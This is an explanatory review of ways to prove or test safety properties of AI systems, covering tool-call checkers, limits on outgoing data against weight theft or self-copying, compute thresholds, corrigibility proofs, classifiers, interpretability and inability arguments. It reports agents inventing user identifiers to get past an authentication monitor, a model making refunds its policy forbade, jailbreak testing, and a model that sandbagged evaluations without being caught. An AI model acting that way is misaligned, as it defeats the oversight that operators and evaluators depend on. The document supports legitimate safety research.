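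Because there are so many pairs to check, even a low rate of false alarms would block almost every harmless virus. Suppose a virus has ten proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein between them, which gives 30,000 pairs. If the check wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000, a harmless virus will set off about 30 alarms. For half of all harmless viruses to pass, the check could wrongly flag only about one pair in 43,000, assuming that errors are independent, and it would still have to catch every dangerous pair.

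Ammann acknowledges that the rule would block some helpful gene therapies, which often use modified viruses because they can enter human cells. She also says that binding to human proteins is too broad a test on its own, since useful drugs do it too. She proposes permitting a sequence if scientists have an antibody that neutralises the protein it encodes, and refusing it if no such antibody can be found. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies on site, and the environment would be monitored for the threats.

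This would allow many useful products that the original rule would block, but it changes what the proof has to assume. The original rule was meant to ensure that nobody could make an infectious virus with the machine. The revised rule would allow some to be made and relies on detecting an outbreak, producing enough antibody and treating people in time. Ammann presents the scheme as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI proposal was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible at all.

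The commenter's claim is too strong in general, since the clearer rule for listed agents is a plausible counterexample. For unfamiliar viruses, though, the commenter has the stronger case so far, because nobody has demonstrated a check that is both sound and permissive enough to use. A fallible version of Ammann's check might still help a company choose which orders to examine first.

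## Limits on actions, resources and time

A developer needs biologists to say which DNA sequences are dangerous, but can record without their help which tools an AI agent calls, how much data leaves a building and how long a program has been running. The developer can observe all of these at the boundary of a system it controls, so predicates about them are almost as good as *opening* was for the gate. The hard part is showing that a limit on tool calls, data or running time rules out a hazard people care about.

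### Rules about tool calls

An AI agent acts by sending *tool calls*, structured requests such as "read this file" or "refund this order", which software can inspect before they take effect. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that checks each call against formal rules, mostly about the order of calls. One of their examples is:

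Before(read(file = f₁), True, open(file = f₂), f₁ == f₂)

This rule requires the agent to open a file before reading it. "True" makes the rule apply to every file, and a developer could replace it with a narrower condition. *After* works the same way for calls that must come later, and *Forall* restricts every call to a given tool.

Agent-C keeps a trace of the session that records each call, its output and any relevant facts from the database. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. For example, if the rules require a file to be opened before it is read and the model proposes to read an unopened file, no later call can undo the violation, so Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. If the model keeps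 failing, Agent-C records an error and takes no action.

Kamath and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound, meaning that if the trace satisfies the rules so far, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. Agent-C also discards a call if the solver doesn't reach an answer in time, so a slow solver causes false alarms but no violations.

Agent-C's guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent might close it later. If the agent then tries to end the session with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the session as an error but cannot make the agent close the file.

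Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each set. In these tasks, the customer wants something that company policy forbids. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions prohibited it.

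| Model and tasks | Followed policy | Followed policy (adversarial) | Did the harmful task (adversarial) | Useful tasks done within policy | The same, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

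With Agent-C, both models followed the policy in every task and never did the harmful one. Kamath and colleagues had written the same policies into Agent-C's rules, so these perfect scores mostly confirm that the software has the property proved in the theorem. The last two columns are more informative, since a checker that blocked everything would also score perfectly on safety. Agent-C slightly increased the number of useful tasks completed, probably because when it rejects a forbidden call, it makes the model look for a permitted one. The main drawback was the extra time. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without any checks.

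The proof covers the formula, which may differ from the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The paper's formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to this customer. The proof does not reveal this mistake, though another rule or the refund tool itself may catch it.

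Such rules can prevent hazards such as showing a customer's order to a stranger or deleting a protected file. The domain assumptions are that every action goes through the checker and that the database's facts are correct. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the database while the agent is working.

The rules work well because each tool in the benchmark does one narrow thing. If an agent has a tool that runs any command, the danger depends on the command's text, and by Rice's theorem no checker can correctly classify every program by what it does. Agent-C also doesn't check the content of the model's written answers, so it would not stop a model from giving a novice dangerous advice.

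### What agent verification covers so far

Dantas and colleagues' survey of research on verifying AI agents compares seven systems, including Agent-C. The systems handle the order of calls and the safe use of tools best. Agent-C only partly checks whether the credentials an agent supplies, such as account numbers, are genuine, and the other six do not check this. Most of the seven also do not address what can go wrong when several agents interact.

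The gap in checking credentials may be serious. In one study on τ-bench, when a monitor blocked a call, the agents often made up user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe calls, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, which Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax".

Agent-C had the opposite result on the same benchmark. Model size does not explain the difference. The verifier tax study used two fairly small open models, but Agent-C improved the results of Qwen3-8B, which is even smaller, raising the share of retail tasks it completed within policy from 11% to 42%. The difference may arise because Agent-C has the model generate a permitted alternative, though nobody has tested the two methods side by side. Dantas and colleagues give both findings their lowest certainty rating.

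According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of only about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a realistic software project may need hundreds. Some tools check a complete workflow before it starts. One of them, AgentProof, can check a workflow of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. It found that 55% of 18 workflows broke a rule about human approval. However, most agents decide what to do as they go, so there is no complete workflow to check in advance. A runtime checker can handle such agents by examining each call as it arrives. But if two permitted calls are harmful only in combination, it will miss the harm unless somebody has written a rule about that combination.

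### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can make it slow to copy a model out of its data centre by limiting how much data may leave each day. If the smallest useful copy has size S and the daily limit is c, then a full copy needs at least S/c days to leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day:

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

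The rule "no more than 10 gigabytes leaves on any day" therefore rules out one route to replication, the removal of a complete copy in less than 100 days. It applies equally to a human thief and to an AI system copying itself. The limit is a sufficient-condition proxy with three domain assumptions:

- all outgoing data counts towards the limit, including backups and any drives that people carry out;
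- none of the weights had already left before the limit began;
- no useful copy is smaller than 1 terabyte.

The third assumption is the weakest. The table shows how the delay changes if smaller copies are useful.

| What leaves | Size | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 1,000 GB | 100 days |
| The weights, rounded to half the size | 500 GB | 50 days |
| The weights, rounded to a quarter of the size | 250 GB | 25 days |
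| A distilled model | 40 GB | 4 days |

Nobody knows how to prove a minimum size for a useful copy, and that minimum depends on what counts as a copy. A cautious developer could plan for the 40-gigabyte model, but would then need a limit of only 0.4 gigabytes a day to get a delay of 100 days.

The limit must also allow legitimate traffic. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens. A company that sends its users 100 times as much text would need a limit of 1,000 gigabytes a day, which is enough to send out the original weights in a single day. The method therefore best protects models with few users, such as those a developer is still testing.

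Even a 100-day delay only gives people time to notice a problem. If the weights must never leave, the argument also needs the assumption that somebody will detect and stop the transfer before it finishes. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. It hoped to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being detected.

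*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar limit for a different hazard, a secret training run that breaks a treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a model's answers to users, but training one large model across many groups requires the chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code. The domain assumption is that training across slow connections remains inefficient, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training is making inspection harder.

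### Limits on training compute

Some laws set thresholds for *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which brings extra duties for the developer. California's SB 53 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither law bans models above its threshold.

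A limit on the number of operations is exact, and an inspector can sometimes prove that a developer has stayed below it. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. If they have run for only 60 days, they cannot have reached that total. Scher and Thiergart describe a more general method called "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Both methods work only if the inspectors know about all the chips, which would be hard to establish if a government wanted to hide some.

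A compute threshold, unlike the limit on outgoing data, is only a proxy for danger. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may still help with a weapon, since better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute. A huge model trained only to forecast the weather might pose no comparable danger.

Scher and Thiergart claim only that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk". They use compute thresholds partly because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a convincing safety case would contain. They also say future agreements may need to cover later training and the compute a model uses to answer questions.

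The EU's rule also treats compute as evidence of danger, not as its definition. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model does not pose the risks in question, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. This use of compute is reasonable because it helps officials decide which models to examine more closely.

### Limits on time

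Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying an AI system for one limited period at a time, which limits the build-up of modelling errors. A fixed period, or *horizon*, also changes which questions a verifier can answer. No program can determine for every other program whether it will ever send data to a stranger, but a verifier can check whether a program does so within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

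*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Developers already limit agents' resources, for example by making tools time out and capping the amount of text the model can consider at once. Such limits make safety decidable in principle, as finite memory does for computers, but they only move the problem "from undecidable to intractable". An agent that chooses among 50 possible calls at each of ten steps has about 10¹⁷ possible traces.

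The paper also shows that proving a problem decidable may not give a developer a way to solve it. If dangerous programs can have at most a certain length, there are finitely many of them, so a table could list them all. A program that looks up its answer in that table would always be right, but no algorithm can compute the table from the length limit.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has a more practical result about *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct an AI system or shut it down. The simplest version has a horizon of one decision. The assistant can act immediately, propose the action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. Nayebi scores its choice on five goals, in order of priority:

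1. deferring to the person;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The weights on these goals are far enough apart that the assistant never gains by giving up deference for the other goals. Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for keeping the off switch working, 6 for truth, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, whose score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score from −10 to +10, a gain of 20 points. Waiting also keeps the off switch working, so acting can't score higher on that goal. Acting can gain at most 19 points on the other three goals (12 for truth, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task), so waiting always gives the higher total.

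Nayebi extends the guarantee to many decisions and to agents that create other agents. In practice a developer would have to train a model to estimate the five scores, so the theorem bounds the probability of a violation in terms of the errors in these estimates.

An attacker might modify the agent so that it no longer follows these goals. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Over a finite horizon, which Nayebi calls a "decidable island", an auditor can certify safety in *randomised polynomial time*. The auditor's procedure uses random choices and has a small chance of error, and its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The auditor can also convince others of the result without revealing private information about the agent.

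A certificate for a finite horizon covers only what happens within that horizon. An agent certified for 1,000 steps could use step 999 to schedule a harmful job for the next morning. The specification must therefore restrict the state in which each certified period ends, for example by requiring that no scheduled jobs remain. It must also be safe for the agent to stop at that point, which it would not be if the agent were halfway through landing an aeroplane.

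If these conditions hold, finite-horizon corrigibility rules out one kind of loss of control, in which an agent prevents people from stopping it during the certified period. It does not rule out misuse. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and an agent that always defers will carry out a harmful action if its user approves it.

A horizon isn't always necessary. The proof for the gate covered traces of every length because no button press could lead out of the three safe states. A developer who can find such a set of states for an AI system doesn't need a horizon either, but finding one is much harder for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

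### What public programmes are working on

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organisations. Rules about what AI agents may do came third in its list of the ten most important areas. Formal verification of security properties, which aims to prevent "specific dangerous or unaligned AI actions" such as moving data out without permission, came ninth. Both areas concern narrow properties like the ones above. Formal verification was not among the six areas that the experts considered most cost-effective.

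The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group. Three of the agenda's authors work at Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Anthropic's models unexpectedly reached the internet. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that these companies could profit from the recommendations, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

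Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with the broader goal of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

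The programme's leaders said in an interview about the change (ARIA, 2025) that they expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. ARIA also decided to shift the programme's applied work mainly towards cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new plan still includes ambitious specifications. Ammann wants a language that can express a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. A limit on uplift would take the same form. But the planned applications are in areas like software, computer hardware and power grids, where engineers can model the system much more easily than they can model a novice with a laboratory.

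## Trained classifiers and model internals as definitions of the hazard

Limits on tool calls, outgoing data and running time don't require a definition of dangerous help. A developer who needs one, for example to run a chatbot, can instead train a neural network on examples to classify help as dangerous or not. A *learned predicate*, such as "weapons-relevant assistance", is true or false according to a trained model's output instead of a written definition. Dalrymple and colleagues place formulas that use such predicates at Level 4 on their scale of specifications.

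### What a proof with a learned predicate establishes

Suppose a developer trains a network N to score text from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to help somebody make a weapon. The rule for the chatbot could be:

always (shown(x, y) → N(x, y) < 0.5)

Here x is the conversation and y is the part of the answer written so far. The formula means that users never see text that N scores at 0.5 or above.

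It is easy to prove that users never see text that the classifier N scores 0.5 or higher. The developer puts a filter between the chatbot and the user that releases text only if N has scored it below 0.5. A verifier then needs to check only the filter's code, not the billions of parameters in the chatbot and N. But the same proof would still work if the developer replaced N with a program that scores everything 0, and the filter would then release everything.

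The proof shows that the classifier never fires on anything a user sees, but not that no harm occurs. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Would experts call it weapons-relevant? | N's score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | no | 0.01 | yes |
| An explanation of how factories make vaccines | no | 0.62 | no |
| Advice on producing a weapon | yes | 0.97 | no |
| The same advice in an unusual style | yes | 0.31 | yes |

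The formula is true in all four rows, including the last.

Two domain assumptions would connect the formula to the requirement that the chatbot helps nobody make a weapon. One is that N gives every weapons-relevant answer at least 0.5. The other is that nobody can make a weapon with the help of answers that are not weapons-relevant, even by combining many of them. The first assumption contains the term that N was supposed to define. The developer could use "weapons-relevant" to mean whatever N flags, which would make the first assumption true by definition. But the second would then be much harder to believe, because it would also cover the answers that N wrongly fails to flag.

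More training examples would not settle what N means, because two networks can classify every example the same way and still classify the next conversation differently. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with learning a *reward function*, a numerical measure of what people want: even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data do not determine a single function. Seshia and colleagues suggest that an inexact "likely specification" can be good enough for testing a learned component. That is a reasonable standard for N, but a proof needs a more exact specification.

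The developer could also drop the filter and try to prove that the chatbot never writes anything N would flag. The proof would require reasoning about two large networks at once. Training the chatbot to meet this rule might also teach it to write dangerous answers that N scores too low to flag.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses learned predicates like N to guard some of its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method. People write a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then writes many example conversations of each kind, and the developers fine-tune another model to tell the permitted conversations from the forbidden ones. The constitution for the deployed system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone with the constitution can read and criticise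 it, but the fine-tuned model's output determines what users see.

The first system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor that works in two stages. The first stage is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the chatbot as it writes. The chatbot has already calculated these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

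final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. It needed 3.5% as much computing power as the researchers' own version of the earlier system, which refused only 0.073% of queries. Most of the apparent fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore did not come from the new design.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts looking for a single method that would get the new system to answer eight forbidden questions. They found one high-risk failure, an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got answers to all eight. Attackers have evaded earlier versions, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

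The cut-off determines what the classifier's verdict means. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. "Weapons-relevant" then means more suspicious than 99.9% of ordinary conversations. If Anthropic lowered the cut-off because it was willing to refuse more harmless requests, the predicate would cover more answers, even though nothing about weapons had changed.

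The error figures also depend on learned predicates. Language models wrote the marking schemes for the testers' answers and graded the answers against them. When the researchers ran their best probe on about 7,000 stored attack conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This figure measures how often the probe missed something that other models labeled harmful. It is useful evidence that the filter works, but it does not come from the proof of the formula.

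### Specifying what the weights contain

Since a probe can read a chatbot's internal activity, a specification might refer to that activity directly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that an AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This would avoid having to predict what happens after somebody follows the advice, but the verifier would have to extract beliefs from a network reliably, which is hard.

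The corresponding specification for a capability is "the weights contain no usable knowledge of X". If "usable" means that some prompt or fine-tuning within a budget can elicit the knowledge, this is the same as the budgeted definition of capability. A different definition would have to describe the weights themselves, and someone would have to work out from that description what the network can do.

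Testing behaviour cannot supply the description. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks, one with loops and one that only passes signals forward, whose outputs after a fixed delay are identical for every input. Testing the output at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit can.

Language models differ in the same way. He et al. studied three models from one family that all recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The recall depended on two *attention heads* (components that move information between words) in one model and on three in each of the others. A specification that refers to particular components would therefore need rewriting for each model.

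### A shorter proof for a very small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that understanding a network's internals can make it easier to prove things about the network. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force check proves each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 models.

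The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. If the input is 5, 9, 30, 12, nearly all the weight goes to 30.

They used this structure to shorten the proof. If this kind of transformer gets certain simpler inputs right, it must also get the original input right. Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers from the original: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 5, 9, 30, 12, the simpler inputs use 30, 12 and either 5 or 9. The number of cases to check is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴.

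Other proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. The table shows the average results for the 151 models, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | at least 95.3% |
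| Also approximate parts of the model | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | at least 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder approximations | 2²¹ | at least 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two use an incomplete explanation, so they cannot establish the models' accuracy, even though the models are just as accurate as before.

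Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small unexplained errors as the main obstacle. If each layer of a network could at worst double the error from the layer before, an error of 0.001 could exceed 1,000 after 20 layers. In practice the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why. The researchers found this problem even within a single layer, and they suspect there is often no short explanation for why errors stay small.

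Gross and colleagues bound a model's average accuracy over random inputs on a task with an exact definition, finding the largest of four numbers. A proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability would also need an exact definition of that capability, and "knowledge of how to make a weapon" does not have one. The proof would then have to cover every elicitation within the budget, not just average performance.

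### Proofs about larger networks

Researchers have since moved to larger networks, mostly by proving narrower claims. Earlier proofs each had to be written by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses this by outlining how to build a proof from a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity of many layers using one set of features. The method gives informative bounds for some individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but the accumulated error is so large that the bound for the whole model is uninformative.

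Another approach is to prove that a small part of a network, called a *circuit*, behaves like the whole. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, feed the same image to a vision network and to a copy containing only the circuit. A verifier then proves that the two outputs stay close for every small change to the image. They report that circuits found by testing sample inputs, the usual method, can stop matching the network when the input changes slightly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give guarantees about attention in transformers, also for small changes to one input.

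*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and provable circuits "currently operate on small models". The guarantees are also local, so a proof that covers slight variations of one request does not cover the same request in different words. None of these proofs concerns a dangerous capability.

He and colleagues reached models of up to 7.6 billion parameters by replacing proof with statistical certificates, which allow a stated chance of error. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of attention heads is enough for some task. Certifying such a claim requires only one set that works, and took between 32 and about 45,000 experiments. Certifying that *no* pair of heads is enough requires ruling out every pair. The models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs each, and ruling them out took 100,000 to 300,000 experiments.

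"The weights contain no knowledge of X" has the second form, but it covers every way a network could store the knowledge. Nobody has a complete list of those ways, so the method cannot check them all.

The same researchers also removed a single *direction*, a particular pattern of internal activity, from five models as they ran. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused at most 1.4%. A refusal that depends on one removable pattern is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to comply.

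### Keeping knowledge out and taking it out

If nobody can prove that trained weights lack some knowledge, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. The rule is then about documents:

∀d ∈ training data: N(d) < τ

Here N is a document classifier and τ is its cut-off. The training data is a finite list, so a computer can check this rule exactly.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter first searched documents for words from a list of suspicious terms. One version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a trained classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

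The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge when fine-tuned on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about harmless topics related to dangerous ones. A low score is therefore only a proxy for lacking dangerous knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the experiment shows how to keep a fairly weak model ignorant. Doing the same with a stronger model might be harder.

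To get from the rule about documents to a claim about capability, a developer needs three domain assumptions:

- the classifier catches every document that matters;
- the model cannot work out the missing knowledge from the remaining documents;
- nobody gives the model the knowledge later.

O'Brien and colleagues showed that the third assumption matters. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

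*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge after training by adjusting the weights, and so far it has been less durable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes how supposedly forgotten knowledge can return after very little further training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attributes this to the usual methods, which suppress the knowledge but leave it in the parameters.

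That paper proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into particular parts of a model and then deleting those parts. It uses a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Earlier methods of confining knowledge to one place required training a new model from scratch. An inspector could easily confirm that the experts holding the knowledge had been removed, but would still have to show that none of it remained elsewhere.

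In extreme cases, a network's size is enough to prove that it does not contain a piece of information. For example, a one-megabyte network cannot store a random two-megabyte file. But a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is enough room for the text of thousands of books.

These experiments measure how much training it takes to recover the knowledge, so they fit the budgeted definition well. O'Brien and colleagues' result supports a claim about attackers with a budget of roughly 300 million tokens, which is about one 1,800th of the 550 billion used to train each model. Even that claim is uncertain, because an untried attack that needs less training might work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which presents a more durable method, warns against treating unlearning as a "complete safety guarantee". Its tests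 cover only attempts to retrain the model.

### Labels without guaranteed meaning

A specification could also refer to *features*, internal patterns with labels such as "cultivating a pathogen", but nothing guarantees that a label describes its feature accurately. Researchers usually read features from a simpler stand-in network rather than from the model itself. They train the stand-in to reproduce part of the model's activity with a small number of active features, and software labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it.

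*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how easily the labels change. In one example, the most active features for a sentence were about culturing a pathogen. After a minor rewording that kept the meaning, they were about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the labels would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

Ladner and Althoff tested stand-in networks for five families of models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change in wording, and measured the overlap as the percentage of features on either list that appeared on both. For one GPT-2 stand-in, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 27% in the worst layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 5%. For the other stand-ins, the overlap was 37% to 70% after one synonym and 12% to 38% after rephrasing.

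These tests show only that the overlap can fall that far. For one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff also proved that at least two or three of the top 20 features must survive any combination of synonyms. The stand-in may not be the only cause of the low overlap, since the model's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of the cases where a single word changed. The verifiers cannot yet handle a whole model, so each proof covers only one layer.

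Supporters of interpretability can reply that labels people can inspect are better than none. If the label "cultivating a pathogen" appears on a conversation about yoghurt, an auditor can see the mistake and correct it, whereas a bare score of 0.62 gives the auditor no basis for challenging it. Such labels would be a step from Level 4 towards Level 5 of the ladder, where humans audit every part of the specification.

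Ladner and Althoff trained a stand-in with verification in mind, which cut the proved limit on its difference from the model by about 90%. It also used 81% fewer active features, about 14 on average, which makes it easier to read. They argue that safety auditors can act on the result, although the number of features that provably survive a change of wording rose only slightly.

The reply is persuasive when an auditor is looking for problems. A "pathogen" label on a conversation is a good reason to read it, even if the label is sometimes wrong. A missing label is much weaker evidence that the conversation is safe, because a synonym may be enough to remove the label. A rule that the "pathogen" feature must never fire therefore has the same weakness as the rule about N, because a dangerous request can satisfy it by not activating the feature.

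## Test suites and statistical bounds in place of proof

Nobody can yet prove from a large model's weights that it lacks a dangerous ability, so developers rely on tests. They give the model tasks that an attacker would need help with, and if the model fails, they conclude that it can't help with the attack. Researchers call this an *inability argument*.

An inability argument usually forms part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case is much harder to write for a chatbot than for a reactor, whose setting is fairly definite, because a chatbot's setting is whatever millions of users ask it.

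### The inability argument, step by step

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. They recommend testing the easiest dangerous attacks first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

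They then replace the attack with two sets of proxy tasks, which are "capture-the-flag" exercises where the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark, ideally based on how well people at each skill level do without the model.

In general, suppose that the hazard requires tasks T₁ to Tₙ. The argument has four premises:

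1. Nobody can cause the hazard with the model's help unless the model can do every one of T₁ to Tₙ.
2. A model that can do a real task can also pass the test for it.
3. The model failed the test for at least one task under the elicitation that the testers tried.
4. If any elicitation within the attackers' budget could have passed that test, the testers' elicitation would have passed it too.

It follows that nobody can cause the hazard with the model's help. A theorem prover could confirm this step instantly, but the premises need other kinds of support.

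| Step | What supports it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | expert judgement | the attacker can do the task alone, or knows a route that avoids it |
| Premise 2 | expert judgement, with some experiments | the test is harder than the real task |
| Premise 3 | measurement | a grading error, or too few trials |
| Premise 4 | expert judgement, with some experiments | somebody finds a better prompt or tool |
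| Conclusion | logic | only if a premise is false |

One failed task is enough in principle, because the hazard requires all of them, but it is safer if the model fails several, since the experts may be wrong about which tasks an attacker needs help with.

Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as true, and they suggest assigning each a probability instead. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the three judgements and 99% sure of the measurement, and the errors are independent, the probability that all four premises hold is about 72%.

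The template assumes some claims without support, including that poor elicitation and *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance, are the only important reasons a test might understate what a model can do. It also can't list tasks for kinds of attack that nobody has seen, so it relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues list objections to their own plan: the harm might come too fast, the developer would have strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model, and monitoring may not catch misuse of an openly released model in time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar argument, does not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

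Premise 4 has become harder to defend since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but a developer can no longer assume that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limitation of its alignment tests.

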